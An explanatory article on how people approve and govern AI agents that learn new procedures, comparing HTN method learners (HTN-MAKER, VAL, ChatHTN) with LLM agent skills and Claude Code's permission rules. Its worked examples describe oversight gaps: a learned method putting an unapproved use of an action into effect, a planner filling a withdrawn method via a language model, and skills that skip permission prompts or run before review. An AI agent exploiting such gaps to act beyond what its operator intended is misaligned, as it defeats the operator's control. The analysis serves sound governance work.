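# Governing agents that learn new decomposition methods and skills

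## Methods, skills and what it means to approve them

Many AI agents work from stored procedures, each describing how to carry out one kind of task. In automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions before an agent acts, engineers have traditionally written these procedures by hand. Agents built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also use procedures, stored as program code or written instructions. In both fields, researchers have built agents that write their own new procedures and reuse them in later tasks.

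Work on methods and work on skills have much the same motive. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) describes the need to supply a complete and correct set of procedures as a major obstacle to using planners. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of procedures for LLM agents, points out that a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of error a hundred times still treats the next one as new, because what it worked out is lost when the session ends.

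Whoever deploys an agent has normally decided beforehand what it may do, but that decision cannot account for procedures the agent learns later. Somebody or something must then decide whether the agent may use each new procedure. What that decision covers depends on how the procedures work, and planners are the easier place to start because their definitions are exact.

### How an HTN planner turns a task into a plan

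Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning breaks a task, such as searching a coast for survivors, into smaller tasks until every remaining step is one the agent can execute directly. Those steps are primitive actions. A task that still needs breaking down is a compound task. A method is a rule that gives one way to break down a compound task and the conditions for using it.

The planner represents the world as a state, meaning the set of facts that hold at a given moment. A primitive action has conditions, which must hold before the agent can execute it, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019), in *HDDL*, a proposal for a common input language for hierarchical planners, write the result of executing an action a in a state s as

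γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The new state is the old state with the deleted facts removed and the added ones put in. If the conditions of action a do not hold in state s, the result is undefined and the agent cannot take the step.

In the standard definition, a compound task has no such effects. It is only a name, and its methods define what the name means. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, give the example of a rescue boat with two methods for exploring the coast of an island. One sends the boat round the whole perimeter if it has explored none of the coast, and the other sends it along the remaining stretch if it has already covered part.

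Xu and Muñoz-Avila describe a planner that keeps a list of remaining tasks, the current state, and the plan so far, which starts out empty. The planner takes the first task on the list. If that task is compound, it looks for a method whose conditions hold in the current state and replaces the task with the method's subtasks, leaving the state and the plan unchanged. If the task is primitive and its conditions hold, the planner updates the state and appends the action to the plan. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries a different method. The plan is complete when the list is empty.

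Under Höller and colleagues' definition, a sequence of actions is a solution only if the agent can execute it and the methods can produce it from the initial tasks. Reaching a desirable state is not enough. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019), a paper about the field's planning competition, compares this arrangement to a formal grammar, in which rules rewrite abstract symbols until only words remain. Methods correspond to the rules and primitive actions to the words, so a sequence that the methods cannot produce is like a sentence that the grammar does not allow.

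### A rescue drone with four actions and three methods

A hypothetical rescue drone has four primitive actions. It can scan the ground for body heat, take photographs, radio a position to its base, and send the files in its memory.

| Primitive action | Conditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| heatScan | overZone, unscanned | located, fileStored | unscanned |
| photograph | overZone, unscanned | located, fileStored, photoStored | unscanned |
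| sendPosition | located, linkUp | reported | unreported |
| sendFiles | fileStored, linkUp | reported | unreported |

The fact overZone means the drone is above the search zone, linkUp means its radio link works, and located means it has a survivor's position. Every stored file contains that position, so both sendFiles and sendPosition give it to the base.

The drone's top-level task is survey. Its operator has approved three methods:

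- survey breaks into scan, then report
- scan breaks into heatScan
- report breaks into sendPosition

The methods for scan and report each contain one action, so the method can share the action's name. No approved method uses photograph or sendFiles.

Suppose the drone hovers over an unscanned zone with a working link. The initial state is {overZone, unscanned, unreported, linkUp}, and the task list holds only survey. Planning then runs as follows.

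1. The task survey is compound and has one method. The task list becomes [scan, report].
2. The task scan is compound and has one method. The list becomes [heatScan, report].
3. The action heatScan is primitive and its conditions hold. The planner deletes unscanned and adds located and fileStored, so the state is now {overZone, unreported, linkUp, located, fileStored}. The plan is [heatScan].
4. The task report is compound and has one method. The list becomes [sendPosition].
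5. The action sendPosition is primitive, and both located and linkUp hold. The planner deletes unreported and adds reported. The list is empty and the plan is [heatScan, sendPosition].

No other plan is possible, because the planner had only one method to choose from at each of the three compound tasks. Only the methods exclude photograph and sendFiles from the plan. Their conditions would have let the drone execute photograph in the initial state and sendFiles straight after the heat scan, so a planner that worked without methods and only looked for a way to make reported true could have used both.

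This holds for standard HTN planning. In a variant with task insertion, the planner may add actions that no method calls for, so photograph could still appear in a plan. Implementations of this variant are rare. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) refers to earlier work that reported a lack of them and to more recent implementations that work only under some restrictions. Still, an approver who relies on the methods to exclude an action needs to know which variant the planner follows.

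If a compound task has no content apart from its methods, the domain includes no standard for judging what a new method for scan ought to achieve. Xu and Muñoz-Avila use annotated tasks to provide one, an idea they take from earlier work on method learning. An annotated task is a task name together with the conditions it needs and the effects it must achieve. For the drone, scan could have overZone and unscanned as its conditions and located as its required effect. A reviewer can then test any proposed method for scan against that annotation.

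### Skills for language-model agents

For an LLM agent, the counterpart of a method is a skill, a saved procedure that the agent can reuse. Early systems such as Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saved skills as functions in code. Other agents save them as written instructions, from a one-line lesson to a long checklist. A third form, now common, is a folder built around a text file named SKILL.md.

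Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the folder format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard in December 2025. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires the skill file to open with a short header that gives the skill's name and describes what it does and when to use it. Free-form instructions follow. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. An agent loads the folder's contents in stages. At startup it reads only the names and descriptions, about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. It reads the full instructions when it decides to use the skill, and opens the other files only as the task requires them.

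Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, distinguish a tool, which specifies what an agent can do, from a skill, which also specifies when and how to do it and how to tell that the job is complete. They note that code makes a skill's behaviour more repeatable but brings the usual work of maintaining software, such as testing and version control. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, reviewed 124 papers and found the word used more broadly, for six structurally different things, including small sets of trained model weights, which a reviewer cannot read as text.

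Jiang and colleagues formally define a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that selects actions or further skills, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which the agent calls it. They note that skills resemble HTN methods, which also have conditions and lead to further subtasks. But two differences matter for approval. A method's conditions either hold or do not, whereas an LLM agent typically judges from a written description whether a skill suits the task. More importantly, a standard HTN planner can reach an action only through its methods, while an LLM agent can call its tools with or without a skill. In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic tells users that when a skill seems to lose its influence, the text is usually still in the model's context and the model is choosing other tools or approaches. A library of written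 skills therefore makes some behaviour more likely but does not by itself rule any out, so nobody can derive the only possible plan from it, as one can for the drone.

### From proposal to retirement

A skill's life cycle begins when someone proposes it, often the agent itself after finishing a task. A reviewer, which may be a person, a test, a program or a model, decides whether to admit it to the library, where it is stored for the agent to retrieve in a later task. When use reveals faults or the environment changes, the skill is revised and eventually retired.

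Researchers divide this cycle into different stages. Li lists eight, including one for verification and admission. Jiang and colleagues list seven, from discovery to evaluation and update, and Zhou and colleagues list four: representation, acquisition, retrieval and evolution. Neither of those two lists has a separate stage for deciding whether to admit a skill. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) also finds that systems differ in how rigorously they verify a skill before admitting it.

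There is some evidence that the decision matters. Jiang and colleagues cite the SkillsBench benchmark, where human-curated skills raised agents' pass rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents generated themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. This result concerns usefulness and does not show whether the self-generated skills were also less safe, but it does suggest that agents are poor judges of which skills are worth keeping.

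*From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes a system that admits skills in stages. A new skill starts as probationary and becomes active once the agent has used it often enough and its success rate, smoothed to limit the influence of a few early runs, has passed a threshold. The system may later archive it. If the policy a skill came from is substantially revised, the system rebuilds the skill from fresh evidence instead of patching the old version. This is more careful than saving whatever worked once, but the standard throughout is whether the skill succeeds, and a skill can succeed in ways its owner would have refused.

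Maintenance after admission is less orderly. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, collected 84,200 skills from the code-sharing site GitHub, along with 750,898 recorded changes. They found that most skills get little maintenance and a small number of complex, project-specific skills account for most of the frequent revision. Their sample includes only skill files with more than three recorded changes, so skills at large probably get even less attention. Few of the skills contain explicit steps for checking results or recovering from failure. The researchers also ran security scanners on skills before and after changes that developers had made for security reasons, and reported risk visibly fell after only a small fraction of those changes. Scanners miss problems and raise false alarms, so this doesn't prove that the fixes failed, but a note saying that a security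 problem was fixed is poor evidence that it was.

### What an approver signs

An approved repertoire is the set of primitive actions and the methods or skills that someone has permitted an agent to use. An approver may sign off the list of actions, the set of methods, or both. Rizzo and colleagues, following the standard textbook, write an HTN domain as a pair Σ = (Σc, M), where Σc contains the primitive actions and M contains the methods. When the agent learns a method m, the pair becomes (Σc, M ∪ {m}), and the primitive actions stay the same.

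Suppose the rescue drone learns a method photoScan, which breaks scan into the single action photograph. The drone had four actions and three methods; now it has four actions and four methods. An approver who signed only the list of actions has nothing new to sign, even though a drone that used to register body heat now takes pictures of people. An approver who signed the set of methods has a fresh decision to make. Permission for photograph had been on the list from the beginning without any consequence, and it took a new method to put it to use. (Every such addition can also increase the number of plans the drone is able to form.)

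With LLM agents, the lower layer consists of tools, such as a web search or a file write. Jiang and colleagues observe that people govern tools through permissions for each tool, and skills through levels of trust, sandboxing (running the skill in an isolated environment) and records of where the skill came from. In Claude Code, which combines both layers, users write rules that allow a tool, deny it or require the user's approval each time. Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so instructions in a prompt cannot change them. According to Anthropic's tools reference, a new skill runs through the existing Skill tool, so it adds nothing to the list of tools.

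The separation is not perfect, however. The header of a SKILL.md file can contain an allowed-tools field, which lets the agent use the listed tools without a permission prompt while the skill is active. All other tools remain callable, despite the field's name, and deny rules still apply. For skills that come with a project, the field takes effect once the user accepts a dialog about trusting the folder, and Anthropic advises users to review the skills first. So a new skill cannot add tools, but it can remove a permission prompt that a person would otherwise have had to answer.

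Tools are also much broader than the drone's actions. The action heatScan does one thing, whereas Bash, the tool Claude Code uses to run commands, can do almost anything a computer can. If an approver permits Bash without restriction, what the agent does depends almost entirely on its skills, or on the model if nobody reviews those skills.

Any agent that adds to its repertoire therefore raises five questions. Who proposes the new procedure, and who reviews it? The same system may do both. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it hopes to enable agents to create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. By what standard is the procedure judged? The validation command that comes with the Agent Skills format checks a skill's header and naming, and the probation rule in *From Memory to Skills* uses success rates. When does the review take place? Claude Code normally picks up a new or edited skill file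 within the running session, so if the review waits until the file is in place, the agent can use the skill before it is reviewed. What goes unchecked? The photoScan method passes the test for scan because photograph achieves located, but it also leaves photographs in the drone's memory, which the annotation for scan does not cover.

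## HTN-MAKER and VAL: methods learned from people

In 1972 Fikes, Hart and Nilsson published a way for a robot's planner to combine the actions of a finished plan into one larger, reusable action, called a macro-operator. The planner works out what must be true before the sequence starts and which facts the whole sequence adds and deletes. For the rescue drone, heatScan followed by sendPosition would become a single action with the conditions overZone, unscanned and linkUp. The combined action doesn't need located as a condition because heatScan supplies that fact before sendPosition uses it. A planner that can take both steps at once has fewer decisions to make.

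Soar, a 1980s software architecture for general problem solving, learned in a related way through chunking. When Soar could not proceed, it worked through the difficulty as a separate problem and stored the result as a rule, which it could apply immediately when the same circumstances came up again.

Stored rules take time to use, because the solver has to keep checking whether each one applies. Minton found in 1988 that learned rules could reduce the amount of searching and still make the solver slower, which he called the utility problem. Rules therefore had to save more time than they used, or be deleted. This early standard for retiring rules considered only speed. In a review of the field, *Learning Hierarchical Task Knowledge for Planning* (2025), Langley writes that nobody has yet reported the utility problem in work on learning HTN methods. He expects it to appear in complex domains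 that need many methods, and suggests keeping statistics on each method and removing those whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits.

### What HTN-MAKER receives

An HTN method is more flexible than a simple macro-operator, which replays a fixed sequence of actions, because the planner can carry out each subtask in whichever way suits the current state. *HTN-MAKER* (Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter, 2008) presented an algorithm that learns such methods from solved problems. Hogg's doctoral dissertation, *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks from Traces and Semantically Annotated Tasks* (2011), set out how the algorithm works and what it guarantees.

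HTN-MAKER needs a description of the available actions, a set of examples and a set of annotated tasks. Each example pairs an initial state with a plan the agent can execute from that state. The plan is a flat list of actions, with no indication of which ones belong together or what each was for.

This work introduced the annotated task, which lets a learner that has no methods yet recognise when a plan has achieved a task. In one of Hogg's examples, set in a toy world of blocks on a table, the task of making a two-block pile has no preconditions. Its effects are that the lower block is on the table, the upper block is on the lower one, and nothing is on top of the upper one. The task of inverting a two-block pile has the same effects, but its precondition is that the two blocks already form a pile in the opposite order.

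The effects listed in a task's annotation are the minimum that a method must achieve. Hogg expects different ways of achieving a task to have different side effects, and the annotation does not restrict them. It also cannot directly require a fact to be false at the end, because the kind of planning that HTN-MAKER builds on does not allow negative goals. The operator can instead add a new fact that is true exactly when the unwanted one is false. For example, the drone's operator could add a fact noPhotoStored, have the action photograph delete it, and list it among the required effects of scan. HTN-MAKER would then no longer accept taking a photograph as a way of scanning, but this works only if the operator anticipates the problem.

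Researchers disagree about how much work the annotations take. Hogg argues that saying what a task means is trivial compared with writing out all the ways to achieve it. *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (2019) instead describes annotated tasks as difficult to obtain and labor-intensive. Both can be right, since two lines are enough to define a two-block pile, but an annotation that also excludes every unwanted side effect could be very long.

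### From a solved plan to a method

HTN-MAKER first replays each example plan to work out the state after every action. It then checks every unbroken stretch of the plan (ten in a plan of four actions), taking shorter stretches before any longer one that contains them. If a task's preconditions hold just before a stretch and its effects hold just after, HTN-MAKER treats the stretch as achieving the task and builds a method from it.

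To find the method's conditions it uses goal regression, which means working backwards from the desired effects to the facts that had to hold at the start. In Hogg's main example, blocks B and C are on the table and A sits on C. The plan takes A off C, puts A on B, picks up C and puts C on A. The first two actions yield three methods:

| Stretch of the plan | Task achieved | Conditions of the method | Subtasks |
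|---|---|---|---|
| Take A off C | Make a one-block pile of C | C on table, A on C, A clear, hand empty | Take A off C |
| Put A on B | Make a pile of A on B | B on table, B clear, hand holding A | Put A on B |
| Both actions | Make a pile of A on B | B on table, B clear, A on C, A clear, hand empty | Take A off C, then make a pile of A on B |

For the last of these, the learner starts from the effects of a two-block pile. It has just learned a method that produces all of them, so it makes that method's task the final subtask and replaces the effects with the method's conditions. One condition is that the hand holds A. Taking A off C achieves this, so that action becomes the preceding subtask, and its conditions replace "hand holding A". The learner has then reached the beginning of the stretch, and the remaining conditions become the conditions of the new method.

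HTN-MAKER learns seven methods from the whole plan. It replaces the particular blocks with variables, so it can apply the methods to blocks it has never seen. It still cannot build a pile from two blocks that both start on the table, because the example did not show how.

The learner can often group the same actions in several ways. In the example, it could describe how the first two actions stacked A on B in five ways. One is a method that reduces the task to itself, which could make a planner loop. Another lists both actions, so a planner could reuse it only as a whole. HTN-MAKER therefore first tries to reuse a method it has already learned, choosing the one that covers the longest run of actions. If no learned method helps, it uses the action itself, and if that doesn't help either, it skips the action.

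Skipping lets the system learn from plans that contain irrelevant steps, but it can also remove safety precautions, which Hogg does not discuss. Suppose an operator demonstrates a landing and has the drone sound a warning before it descends. If the task's effects mention only that the drone is on the ground, and no later action needs the warning as a condition, HTN-MAKER treats the warning as irrelevant and leaves it out of the method.

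Conversely, an accidental detail of the example can become part of the method. In Hogg's package-delivery example, a truck drives to collect a package and happens to start at the package's destination. Under its stricter setting, HTN-MAKER keeps this coincidence and learns a method that works only for trucks that start there. The looser setting lets the truck start anywhere, which is clearly better here. The stricter setting can still be useful, because a method that applies in too many situations can slow the planner down.

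### Two correct methods that fail together

The 2008 paper states that HTN-MAKER is sound and complete. Soundness here means that whenever a planner finishes a task using learned methods, the effects in the task's annotation hold. Hogg compares the annotation to a contract that every learned method must satisfy. However, his dissertation gives a counterexample showing that the basic algorithm does not guarantee soundness. The counterexample matters for anyone who reviews methods one at a time.

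It uses a looser definition of a pile. A two-block pile requires only that one block sits on another, whatever is below or above them, and a three-block pile requires that A is on B and B is on C. Hogg calls these definitions perfectly valid, if not necessarily wise. HTN-MAKER then learns from two plans.

The first plan starts with the hand holding B and with A and C on the table. The plan puts B on C, picks up A and puts it on B. From this, HTN-MAKER can learn to make a three-block pile by putting the middle block on the bottom one and then making a two-block pile of the top and middle blocks.

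In the second plan, B starts on C. The plan moves B to the table and then puts A on B, which is roundabout but works. HTN-MAKER can learn from this plan that to put one block on a second that sits on a third, it should first take the second off the third.

Now the planner has to build a three-block pile, starting again with B in the hand. The first method puts B on C and calls for a two-block pile of A on B. The second method applies to that subtask, so the planner takes B off C again, puts it on the table and stacks A on top. It has completed every subtask, but B is no longer on C, so there is no three-block pile.

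If the planner had learned from only the first plan, it would have had no method for taking a block off a pile, so the first method would have been safe to use. That method became unreliable, though unchanged, when the second was added to the library. Testing the second method on its own task would have shown nothing wrong, because it always ends with A on B, so a test has to involve both methods to catch the fault.

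Hogg gives two remedies and proves that either one makes the algorithm sound. The first is to add a final verification step to every method, which the planner can complete only if the task's effects hold at that point. If they do not, the planner goes back and looks for another way. Doubtful methods can still enter the library, but the planner tests the result each time it uses them. The second remedy is to restrict which methods can enter the library. Each may contain only primitive actions, or some primitive actions followed by a call to the same task, so a method for a three-block pile could not call the task for a two-block pile.

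Hogg's verification step requires a task's preconditions, as well as its effects, to hold at the end. A task that inverts a pile of blocks can't meet this requirement, because its preconditions describe the old order and its effects describe the new one. This doesn't affect Hogg's proof, which deals with top-level tasks that have no preconditions. Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planner, which adds a similar check to plans written by a language model, tests only the effects.

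Even with a remedy in place, the guarantee covers only the annotation. HTN-MAKER could learn the drone's photoScan method, which satisfies the annotation for scan, from one example in which an operator had the drone take a photograph over an unscanned zone. An operator who did this once for a good reason would have taught the drone a permanent alternative to the heat scan.

### What the theorems and tests establish

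Hogg proves that HTN-MAKER is complete, meaning that for any domain and any finite set of annotated tasks, there is a finite set of examples from which it learns enough methods to solve every solvable problem that those tasks can express. The proof supplies one solution for every such problem, which nobody would do in practice. In one experiment, six carefully chosen examples were enough for all solvable problems that involved delivering a single package. A few hundred randomly generated examples were enough in most cases.

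He also proves that learning from a further example never reduces the set of problems the planner can solve. HTN-MAKER discards a method only if the library already has an equivalent or more general one. This is good for planning, but for an approver it means that what the agent can do never shrinks by itself.

This kind of learning cannot capture tasks defined by how the agent carries them out, because an annotation describes only a result. Hogg's example is a task that consists of some number of one action followed by the same number of another, where neither action changes any recorded fact. A person can easily write HTN methods for this task, but it has no effect to put in an annotation. Many rules that people set for agents also concern how the agent acts, such as asking permission before every transmission. The operator could work around this by adding facts that record whether the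 agent asked, as with noPhotoStored.

In the dissertation, Hogg tested HTN-MAKER in five standard planning domains: stacking blocks, delivering packages, flying passengers between cities, taking images with satellites and driving planetary rovers. In four of the five, planning with the learned methods was much faster than planning without methods. An extended version for actions with uncertain outcomes was also much faster in both domains Hogg used, a variant of the blocks world and a robot navigation problem. The 2008 paper had reported that, in three domains, the learned methods could solve nearly every problem that the chosen goals could express.

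Hogg used verification steps in these experiments and recorded how often one failed and forced the planner to backtrack, which never happened. This supports his view that unsound combinations are very rare in real domains, although one would least expect them in standard benchmark problems with sensible annotations. None of the tests measured side effects, only whether the planner found a plan, how fast, and in some cases how good the plan was.

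The last of these measures belongs to another extension, which estimates a value for each method and adjusts it with experience. The planner tries methods with higher values first. In the two domains where Hogg tested the system, it produced better plans than ordinary planners that stop at the first solution, and it was much faster than a planner that searches for the best one. Methods with low values stay in the library, so the planner can still fall back on them.

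### Learning from incomplete records

HTN-MAKER's proofs assume that the learner has an exact description of what every action requires and changes, and can reconstruct every state in the example. Records of real work are seldom that complete. HTNLearn, which Zhuo, Muñoz-Avila and Yang published in 2014, extends method learning to partially observed plans, according to *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026). It still needs annotated tasks and a complete sequence of actions, according to *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences*, but the states in between may be only partly recorded.

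Missing facts weaken the guarantee of soundness, because the learner cannot distinguish a fact that was false from one that nobody recorded. It has to infer which conditions best fit the examples, whereas HTN-MAKER derives them from known facts. Langley points out that earlier work by Zhuo and others addresses this problem together with learning what the actions themselves require. If no record mentioned the drone's radio link, such a learner might infer that sendPosition needs only a known position. The planner would then produce plans that look correct but fail whenever the link is down. Verification would not catch the error, because it relies on the same faulty description of the action.

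More examples can reduce such errors, and they no longer have to come from people. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* arranges verified plans written by a language model into a sequence of lessons for a method learner. This saves effort but removes an unintended safeguard. Human experts usually avoid unacceptable solutions even if the task description does not rule them out, whereas verification only shows that a model's plan works.

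### VAL: teaching a task in conversation

The systems described so far never ask a person to look at a method. Interactive task learning, in which a person explains a task to an agent step by step, makes this possible. *Interactive Learning of Hierarchical Tasks From Dialog With GPT* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2023) describes such a system, built around one of OpenAI's GPT language models. The model translates what the person types into a formal description of steps and the objects they involve. When the system doesn't know a step, it asks the person how to do it, then asks the same about each unknown step in the answer.

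If the rescue drone learned this way, an operator might tell it to survey a zone. The drone would ask what surveying involves, and the operator might answer that it should scan the zone and report what it finds. If the drone did not know how to scan, it would ask about that too, and the operator could tell it to use the heat sensor. The conversation would end once every step broke down into actions the drone could already perform. The resulting hierarchy would be the same as the one given by the three methods its operator approved by hand.

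Lawley and MacLellan compared their system with a similar one that used a more conventional language parser, and found that the GPT version handled a much wider variety of phrasing. The language model interprets the person's words but does not decide how to perform the task. The resulting method is a symbolic structure that people can read.

VAL, the more developed system, adds an undo function and dialogues in which the person confirms what the system has understood. *VAL* (2023) reports that the system can learn from a few examples and apply the knowledge in new situations. Its user study supported the claim that the system is usable, which matters because VAL is meant for teachers with no training in programming or AI. However, usability doesn't guarantee the quality of what people teach, since someone may find a task easy to explain and still leave out an important exception.

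The study also listed remaining problems, several of which affect how reliable a user's confirmation is. The language model still made errors in the steps it handled. Users needed help understanding VAL's knowledge and reasoning. The number of confirmation dialogues also needed adjusting. More dialogues give users more chances to catch a misunderstanding, but users who have to confirm every small step may stop reading them.

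VAL's most important limitation is that users can teach it the steps of a task but cannot yet teach it when those steps are appropriate. The operator who teaches the drone to scan with its heat sensor may have a cool night in mind, when a warm body stands out from the ground, but cannot make that condition part of the method. Because the stored steps contain variables, the method also applies to zones the operator never mentioned. The drone can therefore use the method in many situations other than the one for which the operator approved it.

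In STARS, which Kirk and colleagues presented in 2024, a language model writes the plans, the agent repairs them, and a person then only has to confirm them. Answering yes or no takes less effort than explaining every step, but the reviewer has to notice what is missing from a finished proposal instead of starting from their own idea of the task, as a teacher in VAL does.

### Who checks when a method applies

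Langley divides the learning of HTN methods into three problems: finding the hierarchy in a solution, deciding which methods belong to the same task, and finding the conditions under which each method applies. He places HTN-MAKER among the systems that receive the hierarchy from a human trainer. This conflicts with the HTN-MAKER dissertation, where the examples are flat lists of actions and the algorithm builds the hierarchy itself. The algorithm does receive the names and meanings of the tasks, which determine which task each method belongs to. Langley omits interactive task learning, the approach VAL uses, from his review for lack of space. In VAL, a person supplies both the hierarchy and the task names through conversation.

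People therefore review different things in each approach. With HTN-MAKER and HTNLearn, they can review the meaning of a task and, if they choose the examples, the behaviour that the system learns from. The algorithm then adds methods to the library without anyone's approval. With VAL, people review the steps of the method but do not write down what the task must achieve, so there is no independent standard to test those steps against. If an operator used both approaches, a check against the annotation would expose steps that do not achieve the task, and a person reading the method might notice that the warning before landing had disappeared.

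Conditions would remain the weak point, and Langley considers finding them the hardest part of the problem. Methods that analyse a single example, as HTN-MAKER does, can produce conditions that are too specific, while methods that compare many examples need more data or can express only simple combinations of conditions. No person reviews the conditions in HTN-MAKER or HTNLearn, and VAL has none. Langley suggests looking for techniques that learn conditions from very few cases, as people do. He would judge the conditions by whether the method will succeed, so even a learner that met this standard could conclude that the drone may take photographs anywhere it is able to.

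## ChatHTN: methods proposed by a language model and checked by a planner

HTN-MAKER and VAL depend on people to supply example plans or explanations. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) presented a planner that gets missing methods from a language model instead. ChatHTN works like any other HTN planner until it reaches a compound task that it cannot break down. It then queries ChatGPT for a way to carry out the task and checks the answer, without human review, before it continues. Later that year, Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended the system to turn each successful answer into a reusable method, also without human review.

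### How the planner queries the model

One of ChatHTN's test domains is package delivery. To move a package to another city, the planner breaks the delivery into a truck trip to the airport, a flight, and a second truck trip. Suppose it has methods for trucks but none for planes. It can break the first truck trip into loading, driving and unloading, but when it reaches the flight, a standard planner would return no plan.

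ChatHTN sends two prompts at this point. The first contains the task with its annotation, the current state, all the primitive actions written as Python functions, and an instruction not to invent new actions. The model's reply may be loosely worded, so the second prompt is an instruction to restate the steps as exact action names with their arguments. ChatHTN then puts these actions at the front of its task list and continues planning.

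The model's answer can be wrong in two ways. It may include an action whose conditions do not hold at that point, which any HTN planner would detect. Or the actions may all be executable but not achieve the task. To catch the second error, ChatHTN adds a verifier task after the proposed actions, much like the verification step in HTN-MAKER. The verifier is a primitive action that changes nothing and has the task's required effects as its conditions. After the flight, for example, it requires the package to be at the destination airport. The planner makes both checks in simulation, before any vehicle moves.

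HTN-MAKER needed such a step because its learned methods could interfere with one another. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to see something similar with ChatGPT. Their handwritten methods always produced correct plans by themselves, but sometimes failed when ChatGPT filled a gap among them. ChatHTN therefore adds a verifier every time it breaks down a task, even if a person wrote the method.

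This makes ChatHTN sound, meaning that any plan it returns achieves the given tasks. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested it on one problem in each of three domains, removing either a single method or all the methods for one task. They allowed ChatHTN up to five attempts per case because ChatGPT's answers vary. It found a plan in every case, although one delivery problem took all five attempts. When they made a problem unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed sequences of actions, but ChatHTN returned no plan.

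In a standard planner, an operator can restrict an agent by leaving a method out. The rescue drone in the first section, for example, could not take photographs because no method called for them. ChatHTN instead treats every missing method as a gap for the language model to fill. The published algorithm queries the model even when applicable methods exist, if none of them leads to a plan.

Suppose the drone's operator finds that the heat sensor is unreliable and withdraws the only method for `scan`, expecting the drone to stop scanning until someone repairs the sensor. ChatHTN would send the language model the full list of actions, and the model could propose `photograph`. The verifier would accept this because taking a photograph makes `located` true. With such a planner, an operator who wants to rule out photographs has to remove the `photograph` action.

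### From an answer to a method

Querying the model takes several seconds, whereas applying a stored method takes a few hundred nanoseconds. Queries also cost money, and Xu and Muñoz-Avila spent more than $300 setting up their domains and running their experiments. Without learning, ChatHTN has to query the model again even when it has just solved an almost identical task.

In the paper's example, a drone has to bring two survivors, Maria and John, from a location called Zulu to a safe haven. ChatGPT proposes four actions for Maria: fly to Zulu, pick her up, fly back and drop her off. Once the verifier confirms that Maria is at the safe haven, the learner saves a method that the planner can also use for John.

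To do this, the learner has to find out when the four actions will work. Like HTN-MAKER, it uses goal regression, working backwards from the effects. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, give the standard definition. If the facts in g have to hold after an action a, the facts that have to hold before it are

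regr(g, a) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

Here pre(a) is the set of the action's preconditions. The learner removes from g the facts that the action adds, then inserts the action's preconditions. Chen and colleagues' definition applies only if the action adds at least one fact in g and deletes no facts in g.

For Maria's rescue, simplified versions of the three kinds of action are enough:

| Action | Conditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
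|---|---|---|---|
| Fly from A to B | drone at A | drone at B | drone at A |
| Pick up a person at A | drone at A, person at A | drone holding person | person at A |
| Drop a person at A | drone at A, drone holding person | person at A | drone holding person |

The learner starts with the one effect that the task requires, which is that Maria is at the safe haven. It then takes the four actions in reverse order:

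| Action | Crossed off | Facts needed before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Drop Maria at the safe haven | Maria at safe haven | drone at safe haven, drone holding Maria |
| Fly from Zulu to the safe haven | drone at safe haven | drone at Zulu, drone holding Maria |
| Pick up Maria at Zulu | drone holding Maria | drone at Zulu, Maria at Zulu |
| Fly from the safe haven to Zulu | drone at Zulu | drone at safe haven, Maria at Zulu |

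No action deletes a fact that the plan still needs afterwards, so every step is valid. The four actions will therefore work whenever the drone is at the safe haven and Maria is at Zulu. (If the drone can carry only one person, picking someone up also requires it to be empty, and regression would add that condition.)

The learner then replaces the names with variables, marked here with question marks:

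- **Task:** rescueSurvivor(?survivor, ?loc)
- **Conditions:** ?drone is at ?haven, ?survivor is at ?loc, ?haven is the safe haven
- **Subtasks:** fly(?drone, ?haven, ?loc), pickUp(?drone, ?survivor, ?loc), fly(?drone, ?loc, ?haven), drop(?drone, ?survivor, ?haven)

The last condition comes from the task's annotation. Without it, ?haven could stand for any place, and the drone might carry a survivor to wherever it started. After Maria's rescue, the drone is back at the safe haven and John is still at Zulu, so the method applies to him and the planner doesn't need another query.

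Xu and Muñoz-Avila print a shorter method for this example, which leaves out the first flight and requires the drone to be at the survivor's location already. That version would not work for John, because the drone is at the safe haven when his rescue begins. The longer method follows from the four actions in their example plan.

### Problems with the printed formula

According to Xu and Muñoz-Avila, goal regression guarantees that a learned method achieves its task whenever its conditions hold. However, the regression formula they print differs from the standard one in two ways. The points below come from comparing the two formulas and working through the example, not from a published criticism.

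The first difference is that the printed formula stops one action too early. At the last action it returns the task's effects unchanged, so it leaves out the step of dropping Maria off. Applied literally to her rescue, it gives three conditions: the drone is at the safe haven, Maria is at Zulu, and Maria is at the safe haven. She can't be in both places, so the planner could never use the method. Since learned methods reduced the number of queries in the experiments, the program itself probably handles the last action correctly.

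The printed formula also ignores deleted facts. This is a known shorthand, and *A State-Based Regression Formulation for Domains with Sensing Actions and Incomplete Information* gives a version of regression that does the same. The omission is harmless as long as the plan refers to particular people and places. The learner only uses sequences that have just succeeded in the simulation, so no action in them can have deleted a fact the plan still needed.

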